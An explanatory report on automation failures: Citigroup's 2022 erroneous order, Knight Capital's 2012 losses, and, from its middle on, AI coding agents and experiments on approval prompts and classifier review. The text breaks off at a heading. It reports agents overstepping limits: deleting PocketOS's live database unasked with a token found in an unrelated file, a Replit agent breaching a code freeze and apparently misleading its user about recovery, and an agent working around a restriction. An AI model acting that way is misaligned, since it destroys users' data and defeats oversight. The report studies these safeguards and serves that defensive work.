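Banks and brokers use software that splits a large order into many small ones and sends them to exchanges over minutes or hours. A person usually starts the software, but it trades too quickly for anyone to check each step. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a $444 billion order. Automatic limits stopped most of it. The trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about the rest, and the software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

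### A number in the wrong box

Two British regulators fined the brokerage and published their findings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, monitors whether large financial firms are sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader was offsetting part of the risk from a client's trade in index futures. It was a public holiday in Britain, and a tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system.

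The form had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684. The system created a basket of 349 orders, one for each company's shares, across 13 countries.

Several fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader checked only one. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The data feed supplying the price had failed, and the software used −1 as the price instead of showing an error message, which would have been much safer. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares.

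### What the limits stopped

Citigroup's order system had both hard blocks, like the limits on an Airbus, and soft blocks, like those on a Boeing 777. The hard blocks stopped any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single company and let the rest of the basket continue.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
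| The trading software received | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading software rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading software began to process | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last two rows add up to $1.4 billion less than $189 billion, which matches the amount sold.

The totals in the official accounts sometimes differ because they cover different stages. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion and left $196 billion. The trading software rejected another seven orders, which brought the total stopped to $255 billion and left $189 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) lists 65 hard-block warnings, whereas the FCA counts 58 blocked orders, probably because some orders exceeded both hard limits and produced two warnings each.

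Blocks, rejections and suspensions together stopped about 94% of the basket's value. That wasn't nearly enough, because the order was more than 7,000 times too large. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion, 24 times what the trader had intended.

A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since May 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The London desk had only a soft block, set at $100 million.

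### 711 warnings in one box

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The list mixed hard and soft blocks, and the box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once without scrolling down.

The most useful warning concerned the basket's total value. According to the PRA, it was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because the software lacked the market data to calculate one. The missing data therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up.

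The trader then clicked "OK" in a second, final confirmation box, which did show the total of about $196 billion. This mistake is harder to excuse because the total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Still, traders had reason to think that most warnings were unimportant. In November 2020, another trader on the same desk closed a similar warning box and said it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. That time the warning was genuine, and Citigroup took a small loss. People who face repeated approval prompts can easily fall into the same habit of dismissing them. Citigroup could have looked for this habit among its traders, but its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders in the region had good reasons for overriding soft blocks.

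### The staff who were watching

The trading software scheduled the sales across the day, in line with the usual trading volume. It began at 8:56:40 and sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. In the first six seconds, it produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, but the alerts did not stop any trades.

The team that normally read these alerts was on leave, and at 8:48 it had handed the job to a desk that usually watched outside clients' orders. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. As European shares fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. The PRA notes that the monitoring system showed all the alerts coming from a single desk and trader.

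A third team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. (The FCA's notice sometimes says the remaining eight alerts were about large orders, but the numbers fit the PRA's description better.) The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake after opening a risk report at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report showed an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and the position was growing quickly. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts.

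Noticing the error therefore took more than ten of the 14 minutes. By then, much of the harm to the market was done. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Stockholm's main index fell by 7.9%, according to Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

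Software limited the damage from a person's mistake at Citigroup, whereas people at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, introduced a software fault and then couldn't stop it quickly.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to an old function called Power Peg. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg.

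In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

When the market opened on August 1, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in others.

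Knight had some warning. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

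Knight also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to diagnose the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew at an average rate that would have triggered an automatic block at that level in about a second.

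Knight lost more than $460 million, mostly because its buying had pushed up prices and it then had to sell the shares for less, as The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) explains. Knight's share price fell 32% that day and 63% the next. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

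### Checks before an order is sent

US rules already required Knight to have better controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders that:

- would take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- exceed suitable limits on price or size;
- appear to be duplicates.

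The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the router itself created the unwanted orders, so those checks could not catch them. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

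Citigroup had a similar failure in May 2021. Four months earlier, it had switched off a check that duplicated another, and a software bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders. Its router then sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one company's shares, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing unusual because their alerts depended on the disabled control.

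### Cancelling trades afterwards

Exchanges can repair some of the damage by cancelling trades. In the United States, they do this for "clearly erroneous" trades, which are those at prices far out of line with the market. A trade that someone made by mistake doesn't qualify unless it was at such a price.

This rule did little to help Knight. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 140 companies' shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Shares in one of the six, Wizzard Software, had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. Most price movements were much smaller. The SEC counted only 37 companies whose shares moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

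A narrow rule on cancelling trades protects those who traded with the firm that made the mistake. Someone who bought shares from Knight may have sold them again within minutes, and cancelling the first trade could leave them owing shares they no longer had. In a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty. A narrow rule also makes firms pay for their own mistakes, which gives them a stronger reason to prevent errors.

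Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel Citigroup's trades, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022). The TRADE's *Nasdaq Nordic and Baltic trading back up and running after technical glitch* reports that Nasdaq did cancel trades in July 2025, but after the exchange's own systems failed.

### When a limit blocks a good order

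The main objection to hard limits is that they also stop legitimate large orders. The PRA gives an example from May 2018, when a Citigroup client wanted to move its shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares in one company at the same closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, and the exchange rejected both.

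Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase but not the rejected sale. They split the purchase in two, and only the first part, for two million shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, this purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning. Citigroup lost $2.7 million on a trade that should have had almost no market risk.

The exchange's limit contributed to the loss, but Citigroup knew about the limit and could have planned for it. The bank later changed its software to check each exchange's limits and avoid exceeding them. This keeps the protection while making it less likely that an order is wrongly blocked.

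Firms can also choose limits that fit the shares in question. A fixed limit of $2 billion may be far too high for a small company. Many firms therefore compare an order with the shares' average daily volume:

order size (%) = 100 × shares in the order ÷ average number of shares traded per day

The London desk had a soft block at 30% on this measure. Citigroup had a hard block at 95% for orders that bypassed its trading algorithms, but not for orders that used them. The FCA found that the same hard block would have stopped every order in the mistaken basket.

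Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had made these changes:

| Limit | On May 2, 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | Hard block at $2 billion | Hard block at $250 million |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft block at $100 million | Added a hard block at $4 billion |
| Order compared with average daily volume | Soft block at 30% | Added a hard block at 95% |
| Price movement since the order arrived | Suspension at 15% | Suspension at 5% |

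These settings are still a compromise. The 2018 client's order was 150% of average daily volume, so the new block would stop it if a trader sent it to the algorithms whole. The $4 billion basket limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell in 2022. It would catch a very large mistake, but another limit would have to catch smaller ones.

Limits also need regular review. Citigroup raised the price-movement limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. On another system, traders changed a maximum trade size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. Only 31 of those changes were increases, but the maximum wasn't really a hard limit for the traders, because they could change it themselves.

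### Why the firms paid

The FCA fined Citigroup's London brokerage £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, for a total of about £61.6 million. Both regulators gave a 30% discount for settling early. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German brokerage €12.975 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The Helsinki exchange fined the German brokerage another €350,000 (Finextra, *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*). Insurance Journal (2025) reports a Swiss fine of 500,000 francs. Knight paid the SEC $12 million in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

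All these penalties fell on companies. The British notices don't name the trader, who later left Citigroup, according to Caproasia's *Citigroup Fat-Finger Trader Received 711 Warnings But Approved the Orders* (2024).

A Citigroup spokesperson told the press that the incident "arose from an individual error". An individual error did start it, but British rules require firms to have systems that prevent mistaken orders, so firms are expected to plan for traders' mistakes. Nobody could predict which trader would type a number in the wrong field, or when, but Citigroup could predict that someone eventually would. Citigroup, unlike the trader, had the power to add a basket limit in London, and it had used one in New York for nine years.

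The firm's breach therefore began long before May 2. The FCA based its fine on the revenue that desks using the order system had earned since May 2013, when New York got its limit. The PRA had also warned Citigroup repeatedly about weak trading controls. Markets Media (2024) notes that BaFin held the German brokerage responsible even though the brokerage had outsourced its monitoring to London.

The trader still deserves some blame. The final confirmation showed the $196 billion total, and the trader had time to read it and cancel, so the trader is a poor example of Elish's moral crumple zone. But the trader's carelessness doesn't excuse Citigroup, because the missing limit was supposed to protect the market from careless traders.

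A weakness of fining only the company is that shareholders bear the cost, while the managers who left out a control may pay nothing. The US requirement for a chief executive's signature is meant to make senior managers take more responsibility. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate saying that the firm had "processes" to comply, when it should have said that the firm's controls did comply. The SEC found the mistake unintentional and brought its case only against the firm.

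The fines also mattered much more for Citigroup than for Knight. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its fine, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent another error. Citigroup's British fines alone exceeded its $48 million loss. That loss did not include the harm its mistake caused to investors who sold while prices were down.

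## The PocketOS database deletion and limits on software agents

At Citigroup, a person made the mistake and software carried it out, but an AI agent can make the mistake itself because a language model chooses its actions. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next command. Programmers use such agents to write and fix code, often on computers that also hold the passwords to a company's live systems.

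On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups too. Crane, the founder, gave an account of it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its side the following week in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

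### From a login problem to a deleted database

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. A person could have sorted this out if the agent had stopped and asked. Instead, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents and judged that they could carry out well-defined tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when to hand a problem back to their owner.

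To delete the volume, the agent needed an *access token*, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data.

PocketOS could have prevented this by keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it. A token that worked only for domains would also have stopped the deletion, but Crane says Railway didn't offer one and every token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did have narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Both could be largely right, because the narrower tokens limited where the holder could act but apparently not what the holder could do there. So a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete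 its data.

A person would have had little chance to intervene when the agent found the token because, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*, agents can read files without approval. The deletion was a terminal command (a typed instruction to the computer). Cursor says these commands need the user's approval by default, although users can switch to automatic approval. Crane doesn't say which setting PocketOS used, so it isn't clear whether anyone had the chance to refuse. Even a fairly careful person might have approved the command. Although it contained the word "volumeDelete", it identified the volume only by a code and didn't show that the volume held live customer data.

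Railway carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation, so nobody could stop the deletion once the agent had sent the request. Crane argues that hosts should require a step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated programs had always relied on Railway to run any request with a valid token. A confirmation step could break those programs, since there may be nobody present to answer.

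### Getting the data back

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

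The data came back on Sunday, after PocketOS's customers had spent a day working without it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Cooper restored it within 30 minutes of finding out about the problem.

Crane had thought the newer backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups *look* unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure.

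PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that a deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent. A deletion made by hand on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway's documentation already described deletion by a program as permanent, so the company knew of the difference before PocketOS lost its data.

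### Making deletion reversible

After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. This raised *T* in the earlier inequality, the time available to a person, from at most nine seconds to 172,800. Crane had noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have left him ample time to cancel the deletion.

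Unlike a block, a delay doesn't require anyone to predict which deletions will be mistakes. It also lets legitimate deletions go ahead, so it avoids most of the harm of wrongly blocking them. It still has drawbacks, because customers may have a good reason to erase data at once, and a volume awaiting deletion can be confusing. That August, a customer, meirelon, reported a fault to Railway in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* because deleted volumes were still visible. Meirelon had kept repeating the deletions, not realising that they had worked.

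The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Railway now emails the customer a link to cancel it, which makes this more likely. The agent's token also must not allow it to shorten the delay or delete the spare copies. And the method only suits actions that can be held back or undone, such as deleting a database. It can't help once someone has read a confidential email.

Many computers have no such delay for commands that delete files. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. The following month, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At more than 400 files a second, someone watching the screen would probably have lost thousands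 before reacting. Claude Opus 5 was a newer model than the one PocketOS used, so better models had not eliminated the problem.

### Instructions and permissions

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and Cursor adds its own. These rules are part of the text that the model takes into account when it writes a command, so they can at most lead it to refuse. Crane calls written rules for a model "advisory, not enforcing". A token that doesn't allow deletion blocks it from outside the model, because Railway's computers reject the request whatever the model has written.

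When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user requests them. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation is new text generated after the action, not a log of what caused it, so this reply is weak evidence of the cause, although Crane treats it as a confession.

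The rule was also poorly worded for this case. Read literally, it covered git commands but not database volumes, so the model had to extend it to a case its author hadn't mentioned. Permissions can be badly written too. PocketOS's token allowed far more than Crane realised, and Railway's computers enforced those overly broad permissions exactly as set.

A similar failure had already made news in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent made by Replit deleted a user's database during a "code and action freeze", despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent evidently could still change the database during the freeze. It also appeared to mislead the user, Jason Lemkin, about whether the data was recoverable. People repairing the damage should therefore check the system directly instead of relying on the agent's description.

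Many people who build coding agents favour limits outside the model. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations and then surveyed 80. About 81% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits "below the prompt layer", meaning in the software around the model. The methods include:

- checking each command before it runs;
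- giving the agent only the access its task needs;
- running it in a *sandbox*, an enclosed part of the computer;
- requiring a person's explicit authorisation.

The survey measured opinion, not how many accidents these methods prevent. Enforced limits still have to be well built. One interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour on a blocked task before finding a flaw in the restriction that let it broadcast messages.

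### Why agents often have too much access

Strict limits can make an agent much less useful. Lyu and colleagues found that some teams knowingly left out safeguards that might reduce performance. One interviewee said, "we run with our eyes closed and deal with problems when they occur."

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. A programmer may not know in advance which files or services an agent will need. Giving it broad access avoids repeated interruptions and usually causes no problems.

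Cursor has tried to reduce this burden with a second AI model that reviews risky actions before they run. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how the model compares each action with what the user asked for. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can then try something safer. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of their agents' actions blocked.

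This might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the reviewer is also a language model and can misjudge an action. Cursor warns users that the feature "is not a security boundary". The low number of interruptions makes the feature convenient but isn't evidence that it is safe, because Gomes and McPeak give no figure for how many dangerous actions it lets through.

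### When an agent loses its instructions

A language model can only take account of the text in its *context*, a working memory of limited size. When a long task fills the context, the software around the model often replaces older text with a summary. A summary of the goal and progress can seem complete even if it omits what the agent must not do. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which overflowed their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

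*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure in simulated office and computing tasks. There was no attacker, and the agent always had a permitted course of action. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether a summary left out the agent's limits, and whether the software made a forbidden action possible. They counted a failure only if an unauthorised action changed something.

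The first experiment used five models and six tasks, with five runs of every combination, for a total of 1,200 runs. Each figure below is the failure rate in 300 runs:

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available, whatever it has forgotten. Urgency had a smaller effect than memory, raising the failure rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible.

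The researchers then tried ten new tasks, all urgent and all with a forbidden action available. With the limits missing, the agents failed in 62% of 250 runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 92%. With the full instructions still in the context, they failed in none of 250 runs.

A final comparison tested whether summarising itself caused the failures. On four of the ten tasks, agents failed in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits and in none of 100 runs when it kept them. In one task, an agent had to prepare a plan for returning a live service to an earlier version, but wait for the person in charge before carrying it out. The agent changed the live service itself when the summary left out this restriction, whereas the same model asked for permission when the summary included it.

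Ying and colleagues recommend storing limits separately from the rest of an agent's history, so that summaries can't drop them. Their results support this, but the 62% and 87% rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately removed the limits from the summaries and didn't measure how often ordinary summaries omit them.

Keeping the instructions in memory also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow them. In the first experiment, agents that still had their limits in memory failed in 28 of 300 runs. Even the later result of no failures in 250 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.2%. The PocketOS agent could quote its rules when Crane asked, so it probably hadn't forgotten them, and its failure looks more like those 28 runs.

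### Four parties and the blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, but some of Railway's customers thought he shared the blame. When sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change its system, someone replied that customers should be fine if they didn't leave a powerful key "in a random file like this guy did".

PocketOS controlled where it kept the token, and it had a duty to its customers to keep a recent backup somewhere else. But Crane says he wouldn't have stored the token there if he had known what it could do, and that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. This defence is fair on the token but weaker on the backups, since Railway stated the risk in its documentation, although Crane complains that the warning was hard to find.

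Railway accepted part of the criticism. Abdelwahab admitted that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required, and that customers couldn't easily tell which type of token to choose. Tom's Hardware also interpreted his post as accepting some blame. Cooper placed more of the responsibility on the customer, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions.

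Railway's weakest point is that it had already built a 48-hour delay for people using its website but left it out of the route that programs use. Crane also notes that Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. The PocketOS agent didn't use that connection, which Abdelwahab says offers only a fixed set of tools and needs no token stored on the computer. Still, Railway was encouraging customers to use agents while agents could still use the older route.

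Crane accuses Cursor of advertising protections that didn't work. He points out that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what agents could do. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either. Cursor warns in its documentation that its list of pre-approved commands is "not a security guarantee". How much this warning helps Cursor depends partly on whether PocketOS had turned off the approval prompts.

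Anthropic's share of the responsibility depends on what it knew about the model and whom it told. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* says that the company's report on Opus 4.6 found the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. Staff had also seen "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. The PocketOS deletion was therefore a known kind of failure. Publishing the finding gave companies such as Cursor a reason to add outside limits, but few small businesses are likely to read a technical report before using a coding tool.

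Cursor has also blamed a user's access settings in a separate dispute. In an April 2026 thread on its forum, *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user complained that the default settings were unsafe and that approving every command defeated the purpose of an agent. A staff member answered that Cursor's sandbox confines the agent to the user's workspace, and that this user had chosen the entire disk as the workspace. Like Cooper's remark about the token, the answer correctly identifies a risky setting but doesn't explain why the product let someone choose it without a clear warning.

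Better settings don't always help, either. In *Critical incident*, another user reported that an agent had left its project and deleted the Documents folder. Cursor's staff called this "a known issue" and explained that External-File Protection covers the agent's editing tools but not terminal commands. They advised the user to restrict automatic commands and keep backups. The advice is sensible, but users could reasonably expect a feature with that name to protect files outside the project.

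## Experiments comparing human approval, advance rules and automatic checks

The fewer commands an agent can run automatically, the more its user has to approve by hand. People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call *approval fatigue*. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how well people review an agent's actions. One compared human review with rules that people set before the agent started work, and the other compared it with the automatic check in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

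### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry, to supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and wrapped up the travel plans. Eleven were part of its assigned work. The other seven were *overreach*, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

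The participants worked in one of three ways:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people shared the decisions with an automated reviewer. A language model had judged each action beforehand, allowing eight and passing ten to the person.
- 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The choices were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". Five actions outside these categories ran without a prompt.

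| | Approving everything | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

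The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but setting them took time. The estimated saving compared with approving everything was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. A longer day with more actions might show a clearer saving, since people set the rules only once.

The automated reviewer left the final decision on all seven overreaching actions to people. The 53.9% is therefore another measure of how people respond to prompts, not of how well a model can block actions by itself.

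### Why the rules settled so little

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 of them, and 114 were "Ask me first". Only 26 rules decided anything in advance. The table follows the 245 overreaching actions that these people faced, seven each:

| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
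| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

An "Ask me first" rule postpones the decision until an approval prompt appears. When the prompts appeared, people approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. People who had set no rules and decided on each action by hand allowed only 40% of the same seven actions.

Some of this gap may come from who saw the prompts. People strongly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could choose "Never" and would then see no prompt about it, so those who were asked would tend to be more permissive. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because 60% of overreaching actions ran under standing rules even when counting all participants and the automatic blocks. Yan could not establish why. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt that the system was already protecting them, although they reported no more control than the other participants.

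Participants could have made better use of the rules on private information. None of the assigned work required private data, so "Never" would have blocked both private-data actions without hindering it. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "Ask me first", and when the assistant asked, they approved 32 of 46 requests. They understandably kept the choice open, since they could not have known in advance that they would never need to say yes. Some also changed their minds. Yan had asked participants about similar actions before the simulated day, and people later approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had answered "Never" to.

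Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it. All 31 people with an "Ask me first" rule for the call approved it, as did 30 of the 34 who approved everything by hand. When that call is excluded, the approval rates are still 61% and 32%, so disagreement over what counts as helpful doesn't explain the gap.

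The experiment has other limits. It lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. The categories were also broad, so a person who wanted the assistant to book a $35 ride but not a lounge pass couldn't express that with a single rule about spending. For that person, "Ask me first" may have been the best available choice.

Yan first assigned people to the three conditions at random, then recruited more people for standing rules only, to bring that group closer in size to the others. Nineteen of its 35 members came from this later round. Among the 94 people from the original round, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points (4.4 to 33.5), so the later recruits didn't create the result. However, only 16 people in the original round had standing rules.

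Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a real preference, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. Asking the user to confirm the rule only helps if they read that prompt more carefully than the earlier ones.

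### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, much as in Cursor's Auto-review, a second AI model called a classifier replaces most approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, such as terminal commands, the classifier makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders anything it flags at greater length. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

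Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

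The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings at once had also learned that most of them were unimportant.

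Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. The two rates aren't fully comparable, however, because users can also reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

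According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files; some cases involved both. For people who skip the prompts, the classifier adds a check they didn't have before.

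### How far to trust the comparison

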